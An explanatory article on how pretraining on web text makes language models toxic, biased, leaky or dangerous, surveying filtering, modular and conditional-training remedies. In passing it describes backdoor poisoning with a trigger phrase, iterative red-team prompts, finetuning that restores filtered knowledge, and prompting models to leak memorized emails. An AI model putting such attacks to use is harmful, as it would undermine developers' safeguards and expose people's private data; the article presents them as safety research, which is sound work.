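# How pretraining on internet data produces misaligned language models

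## What unwanted behavior does a language model learn from internet text, and why?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not yet act as an assistant. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage that still uses documents but gives more weight to selected or synthetic ones. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It uses example conversations, data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

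The internet contains insults, prejudices, false claims, private email addresses and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and base models learn all of these. A model is misaligned when its text or actions go against what developers and users want, which covers anything from an insult to deliberate deception. Post-training suppresses much of this behavior, but it is less clear how much post-training removes, which is why some researchers want to change pretraining itself.

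### The training objective

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard objective. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of these losses, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability the model assigns to the training text.

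Across all the places in the data where the same opening occurs, the average loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is how often each continuation follows in the data and q is the probability the model gives it. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of p, which does not depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its data, whatever the data contains.

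Suppose 2% of the continuations of some opening in the training data are insulting. A model that also assigns insults a 2% probability has an average loss of 0.141 bits on the choice between insulting and not insulting. A more polite model, at 0.1%, has a loss of 0.201 bits, and a ruder one, at 10%, has a loss of 0.215 bits. Training moves both of them toward 2%, because the loss depends on how often a continuation occurs and not on whether it is desirable.

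People sample from models many times, and if 2% of samples contain an insult, the chance of at least one insult in 25 samples is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. The rate also depends on the prompt. In the training data, insults follow the opening of an abusive forum post much more often than they follow a recipe, and a model that has learned the data well will reproduce that difference.

The figure of 2% is realistic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a commercial toxicity classifier and found that probably toxic documents made up 2.1% of one collection of web text and 4.3% of another, the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a different method on 3 million newer web pages. It found 4.1% toxic content in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.9% in FineWeb and 2.11% in C4. FineWeb and C4 are widely used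 datasets that had already gone through some filtering.

Gehman and colleagues also directly measured how often at least one of 25 samples is toxic. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had five models continue each one 25 times. For GPT-2, the rate was 33% with no prompt, 48% after non-toxic prompts and 88% after toxic ones. For GPT-3, which is about a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested, it was 50% after non-toxic prompts and 87% after toxic ones. If the samples are independent, a 33% rate over 25 samples means that about 1.6% of individual samples are toxic. That is lower than the 4.3% of documents, but each sample was at most 20 tokens long, and a toxic document is not toxic in every line.

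The 48% depends partly on how the team chose its prompts and measured toxicity. The team drew half of its sentences from those that the classifier scored as toxic and then cut every sentence in two, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the first halves of toxic sentences. A model that imitates internet text well should continue those prompts with toxic text. The classifier also overestimates toxicity in text that mentions minorities and in African American English.

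The same study also has better evidence that the data is responsible. Continuing GPT-2's pretraining on toxic text raised the unprompted figure from 33% to 93%, while continuing it on non-toxic text lowered the figure to 9%.

### Bias, falsehoods, private data and dangerous knowledge

Social bias appears in the probabilities that language models assign to text. StereoSet, a 2021 test described in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), gives a model the start of a sentence about a social group and compares the probabilities of a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated ending. GPT-2 and many other pretrained models of the time consistently rated the stereotypical ending as more likely. Recent models do almost perfectly when a test asks them to recognize bias. *StereoTales* (2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on one such test, BBQ. But in open-ended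 text from the models it studied, *StereoTales* found more than 1,500 over-represented associations, and the harmful ones varied with the language of the prompt. That pattern is consistent with models absorbing what people write in each language, although it does not by itself show whether the associations came from pretraining or later training.

Language models learn some falsehoods by imitating people. If enough web pages repeat a myth, the myth is a likely continuation of a question about it. The TruthfulQA benchmark (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how much models repeat the false things people say. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the data were true.

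Kalai and colleagues relate generation to a yes/no problem: given a mixture of strings, half of them valid and half random errors, classify each one as valid or not. Any language model can serve as the classifier if a string counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections. One is the ratio of valid strings to errors, and the other measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays the first correction is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A birthday that is missing from the data also can't be worked out from a pattern. The argument implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least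 20% of birthdays wrong. When someone asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The two kinds of falsehood also seem to respond differently to post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that confident guesses persist because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so optimizing for benchmark scores favors guessing.

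Leaked private data is easier to verify, since a researcher can search for it in the training text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses that appear in the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's correspondence that was part of the model's training data. Checking addresses against the training data is important because models readily make up realistic ones that belong to nobody.

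*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied dangerous knowledge by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered data. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion came from a midtraining stage that gave extra weight to instructive and domain-specific documents. Training continued until the model correctly answered 50% of the questions on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Guessing would score 25%. Some of the model's biology knowledge may have come from the midtraining documents rather than from ordinary web pages.

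These failures fall into two groups, knowledge and dispositions. Email addresses and laboratory methods are knowledge that a model may be able to produce. A tendency to produce insults or stereotypes when other continuations are available is a disposition. The difference matters for remedies. If the training data never contained a fact, no prompt will extract it from the model, although O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the dangerous biology could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. A disposition doesn't depend on a single missing fact, and a model may need to have seen insults to recognize them. Expectations about how AI systems behave are also dispositions. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis concerns these expectations, and holds that learning from text about misaligned AI makes models behave that way.

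### What later training changes

In most of these cases, the evidence for blaming pretraining is that the offending text was in the pretraining data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested experimentally whether pretraining causes cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment such as changing an answer because of irrelevant wording. They finetuned (trained further) two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, which consist of requests with example answers. They repeated each finetuning run three times with different random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models finetuned from the same base model should have similar biases if pretraining causes them, while models finetuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the instruction data does.

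The models' unwanted behavior depended more on the base model than on the instruction data. On the silhouette score, where 1 means cleanly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by pretraining gave 0.104 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028. The pattern held for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had finetuned. However, 0.104 is a loose grouping, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining data from other differences between the base models.

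Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original finetuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the finetuning datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. The bias became visible only after finetuning, but its direction depended mostly on the base model, so testing a base model alone could miss the bias.

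Post-training reduces toxicity most when the prompt is not itself toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning cut the toxicity figure for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.3% to 2.6% with non-toxic prompts, but only from 98.8% to 62.8% with toxic ones. The study is small and defines its measure loosely, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute figures. GPT-2 had shown the same pattern in 2020. Extra training on non-toxic text lowered its unprompted toxicity figure to 9%, but it still produced something toxic for 59% of toxic prompts.

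In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation they call elasticity. They treat a model as a compressor of its training data. Under their assumptions, when the model is trained on a small new dataset, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. Pretraining datasets are orders of magnitude larger than alignment datasets, so the model should lose much more of its fit to the alignment data.

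In one set of experiments, researchers finetuned Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes clearly (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes barely (0.2320 against 0.2327). In a second set, they finetuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either safe answers or favorable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began, before leveling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

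The results support the claim that a little further training can quickly undo alignment done with supervised examples, but they do not establish that the models were returning to their pretraining. The negative data was itself unsafe or unfavorable, so a model that simply learned from it would also score worse. In the first experiment, the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to predict. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity across the whole course of pretraining and alignment, and that their theory assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data. The models were also small, and their alignment did not include RL.

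There is more direct evidence that post-training leaves knowledge in place. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked instruction-tuned models for 200 Enron email addresses, excluding any that a person could guess from the owner's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 15.5% of them. After RL on trivia questions that contained no email addresses or other personal data, it produced 37.0%. The model recovered none of the 100 invented addresses used as a control, and it refused as often as before (8.78% of the time), so neither luckier guessing nor weaker refusals explains the gain. The model must have memorized the addresses before RL. The 37.0% comes from the best checkpoint, however, and the study covers only one kind of data from one company.

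### The open problem

In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list misaligned pretraining as one of 18 challenges for the field. They argue that developers rely on finetuning to make base models safe, but there is growing evidence that it often falls short, so researchers should look for ways to change pretraining. They describe five gaps.

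Data filtering uses rules or a classifier to remove harmful documents. Simple filters miss harm that depends on context, and they disproportionately remove text by and about marginalized groups.

Web-scale datasets are hard to audit because nobody can read them in full. Existing tools can count how often an exact passage occurs, which helps find duplicates and so limits some privacy risks. Anwar and colleagues wanted tools that also find passages with a similar meaning.

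The third gap is the lack of a reliable way to trace an output back to the documents responsible for it. Current methods scale poorly and often miss relevant documents, and no method with a sound theoretical basis covers RL. With a reliable method, Itzhak and colleagues could have looked for the source of a biased answer in the training data, instead of inferring it from which models resemble each other.

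Fourth, the standard objective treats all text as equally good. Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) uses estimates of human preference during pretraining. Its simplest form, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" control token before each piece of text. In 2024, researchers knew little about why this works or how it scales.

The last gap is how to change pretraining to make later safety work easier. A model could look up facts in an external store, which may reduce hallucination and privacy risk, or have an internal structure that researchers can interpret more easily. Developers might also pretrain models that can later forget chosen parts of their data, or that are very hard to train on particular harmful tasks.

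## Can the harmful text be filtered out?

Filtering is the most direct way to change what a model learns in pretraining. A filter scores every document before training begins, and the developer drops those that score above some threshold. Filters differ mainly in how they produce the score.

A blocklist filter counts forbidden words and phrases. It takes very little compute, but it can't distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes one. A trained classifier learns from documents labeled harmful or harmless, so it can take the surrounding words into account. Developers can also give a general-purpose language model a written definition of harm and ask it about each document, which is flexible but takes a lot of compute.

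In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared how well these approaches found information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the filter flags). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition, scored 0.96, and a much smaller finetuned classifier scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole dataset would have been too expensive, so the team also tried combining the two in a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents used to test the filters, which language models had written, were too unlike real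 web pages. They ended up using the small classifier alone.

### What filters miss and what they wrongly remove

When harmful documents are rare, even an accurate filter can remove more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of a billion documents are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 9.5 million harmful documents and misses 0.5 million. It also removes 49.5 million harmless documents, so about 84% of what it removes is harmless. Raising the threshold for removal would keep more of the harmless documents but let more harmful ones through.

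O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem with their blocklist of biology terms. Its recall was 98%, but its precision was only 44% to 58%, on test sets where more than a third of the documents were on the target subject. In the pretraining data, where such documents are much rarer, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of all documents. A classifier then rated only about one in nine of the flagged documents as more likely than not to be on the subject. The blocklist included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics".

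Even if a filter misses only a few harmful documents, those could still affect the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary harmful text, because the planted documents all taught the same response to one rare phrase, while insults and falsehoods vary and compete with other continuations.

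In 2021, researchers documented the harm caused by wrongly removing text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues) and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues) found that making models less toxic also made them worse at predicting African American English and text about minority groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues) found that the blocklist used to filter C4 had disproportionately removed text in minority dialects and pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

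Better classifiers can reduce these errors, but whether a text is harmful also depends on its context. The same slur can appear in an attack, in a court record and in a memoir by the person it was aimed at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists context, cost, classifier errors and the many languages of the web among the reasons why large datasets are hard to filter, although it describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities. Some harmful material is also part of history, and a model can't explain how a genocide happened without learning from texts that describe the propaganda behind it.

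Developers rarely publish enough detail to show how they handle these trade-offs. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is somewhat more specific. Beam's developers removed duplicates and "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. They plan to add detection tailored to individual harms.

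### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for the 6.9-billion-parameter model described earlier, then trained new copies from scratch. They first had a language model extract technical terms from biology papers to build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. They set the classifier's threshold very low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so building and running the whole pipeline used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

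The main experiments compared a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it dropped 4.96% of documents. The team made up for the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

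Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, the strongly filtered one 35.4% and the weakly filtered one 34.0%. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on this version, and the filtered models scored about the same as guessing (24.4% and 26.8%).

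Filtering had little effect on general ability. The average over four general benchmarks was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. The strong filter did lower the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 1.7 points, and most of the weak filter's gain came from one reading comprehension test.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology by finetuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subjects. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking also wore off when the team finetuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed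 the same.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, even though those cover relatively harmless material.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using information in the prompt, but no combination of defenses survived both finetuning and a prompt containing the answer. Because filtered models can use information they are given, a company that keeps its model's weights private could filter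 the training data and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered their model's score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of science, code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above 25%, the level of guessing. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters reduced the score on the 868 questions by 42% and 50%. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, so the experiment could not show a large drop. They did not test whether finetuning would restore the knowledge.

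### Removing less than a whole document

Dropping a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph also discards its harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge they wanted to keep. Their classifier scores each token from the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. They then either let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

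Token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, replacing tokens left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Document filtering left it about as good as one trained with about 30 times less. The token-filtered models also scored close to guessing on two medical exams.

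Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including researchers who need it to develop vaccines. Training a separate model for each group of users would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues instead confined each sensitive subject to a removable part of one model.

The researchers added a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. When the training text is about virology, for example, the main network and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module on this text, but in the main experiment it updated the main network only half the time. On general text, training always updates the main network and occasionally switches on a random module, so the main network learns to work with or without one. Deleting the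 virology module after training removes much of what the model learned about virology.

The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They got five versions of the model by switching modules on and off. Together, these versions took a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models on filtered data, and they performed about as well.

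Modules had a clear advantage when the labels were incomplete. The team hid half the labels and treated the unlabeled text as general text when filtering. The filtered models ended up as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the models with modules. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialized in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text, but they have not tested this directly. They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text.

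The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, and the team measured ability by how well models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks. The team doesn't know whether the separation would survive post-training. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

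### Filtering out toxic behavior

These experiments all removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering protects against unwanted behavior. They compared two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025, one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting finetuning that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and it was substantially worse at resisting prompts that contained examples of compliance.

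O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while dispositions don't. The two models were small, however. Some text could affect both what a model knows and how it is disposed to act. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers on how AI systems could deceive people, which might make a model both less able and less inclined to do so.

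*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to suppress later. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so concepts have to share directions in its internal activations. If toxic text is rare, the direction for toxicity may overlap with directions for harmless concepts, so that suppressing toxicity damages those concepts too. More examples should give toxicity a more distinct direction that is easier to suppress. The paper defines a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

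They then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations detected toxicity slightly better when the 4chan share was 25% than when it was 0%.

The table compares the models trained on 0% and 10% toxic data. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, and the model's replies to them are scored from 0 to 100 for toxicity. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it writes, and preference training trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

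| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicity-Prompts, 0% | RealToxicity-Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
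| Finetuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering produced the largest reductions, but these overstate the benefit because it also damaged the 4chan model's general ability more. Weak steering and preference training are fairer comparisons because the two models lost nearly the same amount of ability. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below that of the C4-only model.

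A 10% share of 4chan is well above the 2% to 4% of toxic text that earlier studies found in web data. But 5% already helped, lowering the scores after preference training to 33.9 and 19.9. The evidence is limited to one small model design and one very recognizable kind of toxic text.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering sometimes makes a model easier to control. They trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

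They argue that this is compatible with the results on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to notice words it has rarely been trained on. Toxic text often uses familiar words in a harmful way, so a model needs examples to recognize it. Relying on unfamiliar words also limits what a filtered model can do within medicine. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so it would be hard to train them to refuse questions about only one of the two.

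### Finding the text behind a behavior

Researchers can now audit very large datasets for subjects they specify in advance. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline processed more than 400 million documents in about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. Rathi and Radford also went beyond keywords. They labeled tokens related to medicine using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features. They then trained a small classifier on those labels, which made it practical to label the whole dataset.

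But the text about a subject isn't always the text that teaches it. Rathi and Radford point out that some documents improve a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it. Training data attribution tries to identify documents by their effect on the model. One approach, which Anthropic applied to large language models in 2023, uses influence functions. These estimate how much an output's log-probability would change if a document had slightly more weight in training:

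influence ≈ ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to compare.

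*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that existing attribution methods are still hard to apply to modern models because the models have so many parameters. It instead uses the model's internal representations to trace unwanted outputs to individual training examples and to phrases within them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies attribution to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. Emergent misalignment usually arises in finetuning, where there are far fewer examples to search than in pretraining.

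*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better decisions about pretraining data than other methods that use the same amount of compute. It also cautions that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. For harmful behavior, a fair test would be to retrain the model without the documents that attribution identifies, and compare it with a model trained without the same number of documents chosen by a classifier that needs little compute.

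## Can a model learn from harmful text without imitating it?

Filtering keeps harmful text away from the model, but Li and colleagues' work with 4chan posts suggests that some exposure can make toxicity easier to suppress later. Pretraining with human feedback (PHF) keeps the harmful text in the data and changes how the model learns from it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* and compared five versions, including filtering.

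### Labels inside the training text

All five methods need a reward function R that scores short segments of text, such as sentences or lines of code. For toxicity, R can be a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sentence is toxic, with a minus sign in front, so that higher scores are better. Let x be a document made of segments x₁ to xₙ, and p the probability that the model assigns to a text. Standard training maximizes the following quantity, summed over all documents:

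L(x) = log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

This is the usual loss with its sign reversed. Filtering uses the same formula but ignores documents whose average score is too low:

L(x) = log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) if the average of R(x₁), …, R(xₙ) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a control token c in front of each segment:

L(x) = log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ), where cᵢ is "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise

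A two-sentence document might then look like this:

> GOOD The council approved the new bus route on Tuesday. BAD Only a moron would ride it.

The model still learns to predict the insult, but it learns that insults follow the "bad" token. To generate text, the developer starts with the "good" token and sets the probability of both control tokens to zero, so the model can't switch to "bad" halfway through. For code, the model may produce a "good" token before each line, which the developer deletes afterwards. Earlier researchers had labeled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each segment worked much better.

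The other three methods change how much each segment counts. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of tokens in good segments, as usual, and lowers the probability of tokens in bad ones. Reward-weighted regression trains on every segment but gives exponentially more weight to higher-scoring ones. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts a running prediction of the score, so segments that score higher than predicted get more weight.

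With conditional training, the model still matches the frequencies in its data, but those frequencies depend on the label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes this as training a model to imitate internet text conditioned on its alignment score.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sentences (2%) are insulting, and that the classifier misses 5% of the insults and raises no false alarms. It marks 190 insults as "bad". The other 10 end up among the 9,810 sentences marked "good", so about 0.1% of "good" sentences are insulting. A model that has learned this data perfectly will still produce an insult about once in every thousand sentences after the "good" token, a twentieth of the original rate. More training data won't lower this rate, because it results from the classifier's misses. Filtering out individual sentences with the same classifier would leave the same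 0.1%, but conditional training also lets the model learn from the 190 insults that the classifier caught.

A stricter threshold lowers the floor but involves the same trade-off as in filtering. In the toxicity experiment, a sentence counted as "good" only if the classifier gave it less than about a 0.06% chance of being toxic.

### The first experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. The first task was to avoid writing toxic text, as scored by a classifier. The second was to avoid writing private data, which a program detected by searching for names of people, places and organizations and for patterns such as email addresses. The third was to write Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide, which a standard tool checked by counting violations.

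The team then sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. The classifier's toxicity scores averaged 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training, which is 92% lower. The conditionally trained model's score was still falling when training ended, so it had probably not reached the floor set by the classifier.

Filtering was the strongest alternative to conditional training. It scored best on Python style and best or second best on the other two tasks. But it also reduced general ability the most on private data and Python. The team estimated this loss by measuring how far a model's output distribution was from that of a much larger OpenAI model. Conditional training was the only method that offered one of the best trade-offs on all three tasks. The filter dropped whole documents while the labels applied to single sentences, so the experiment did not cleanly compare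 removal with labeling. Unlikelihood training worked well only on toxicity, and the two reward-weighted methods barely improved on standard training.

Conditional training only slightly affected performance on ordinary language tasks. After finetuning on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the private-data model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for standard training. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Coding ability suffered more. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working Python functions, the methods that used feedback generally did worse than standard training. Only filtering matched standard training, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two reward-weighted methods.

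The researchers also attacked the models. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts likely to produce bad output, scored the replies, and gave InstructGPT the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, conditional training still beat standard training by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and private data. But scores for every method got worse from round to round, with no clear plateau, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done more damage. Although conditional training did better on average, the most effective private-data prompt listed for the conditionally trained model, a string of placeholder email addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective one listed for the standard model.

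Despite the name "human feedback", nobody rated the training text by hand. Automatic scorers labeled it, and the same scorers graded the results. If a classifier misses a certain kind of insult in the training data, it will miss it in the evaluation too, so these scores largely leave out the insults that make up the floor. The private-data program counts any name or address, real or invented, so a lower score doesn't show that the model leaks less of what it has memorized. All three tasks suit a scorer that looks at one sentence or line at a time. The experiment did not test anything like deception, which depends on facts outside the sentence. A model of this size also could not show how labels affect an assistant that follows instructions or carries out tasks.

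### Rewriting harmful text

In the most ambitious successor, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first had two classifiers score each web document for harm from 0 to 5, and used the higher score because they preferred false alarms to missing harmful text.

A language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. In one example, a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text totaled more than 100 billion tokens. Documents with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. The team then turned these dialogues into articles in the style of educational websites and called the articles "moral education".

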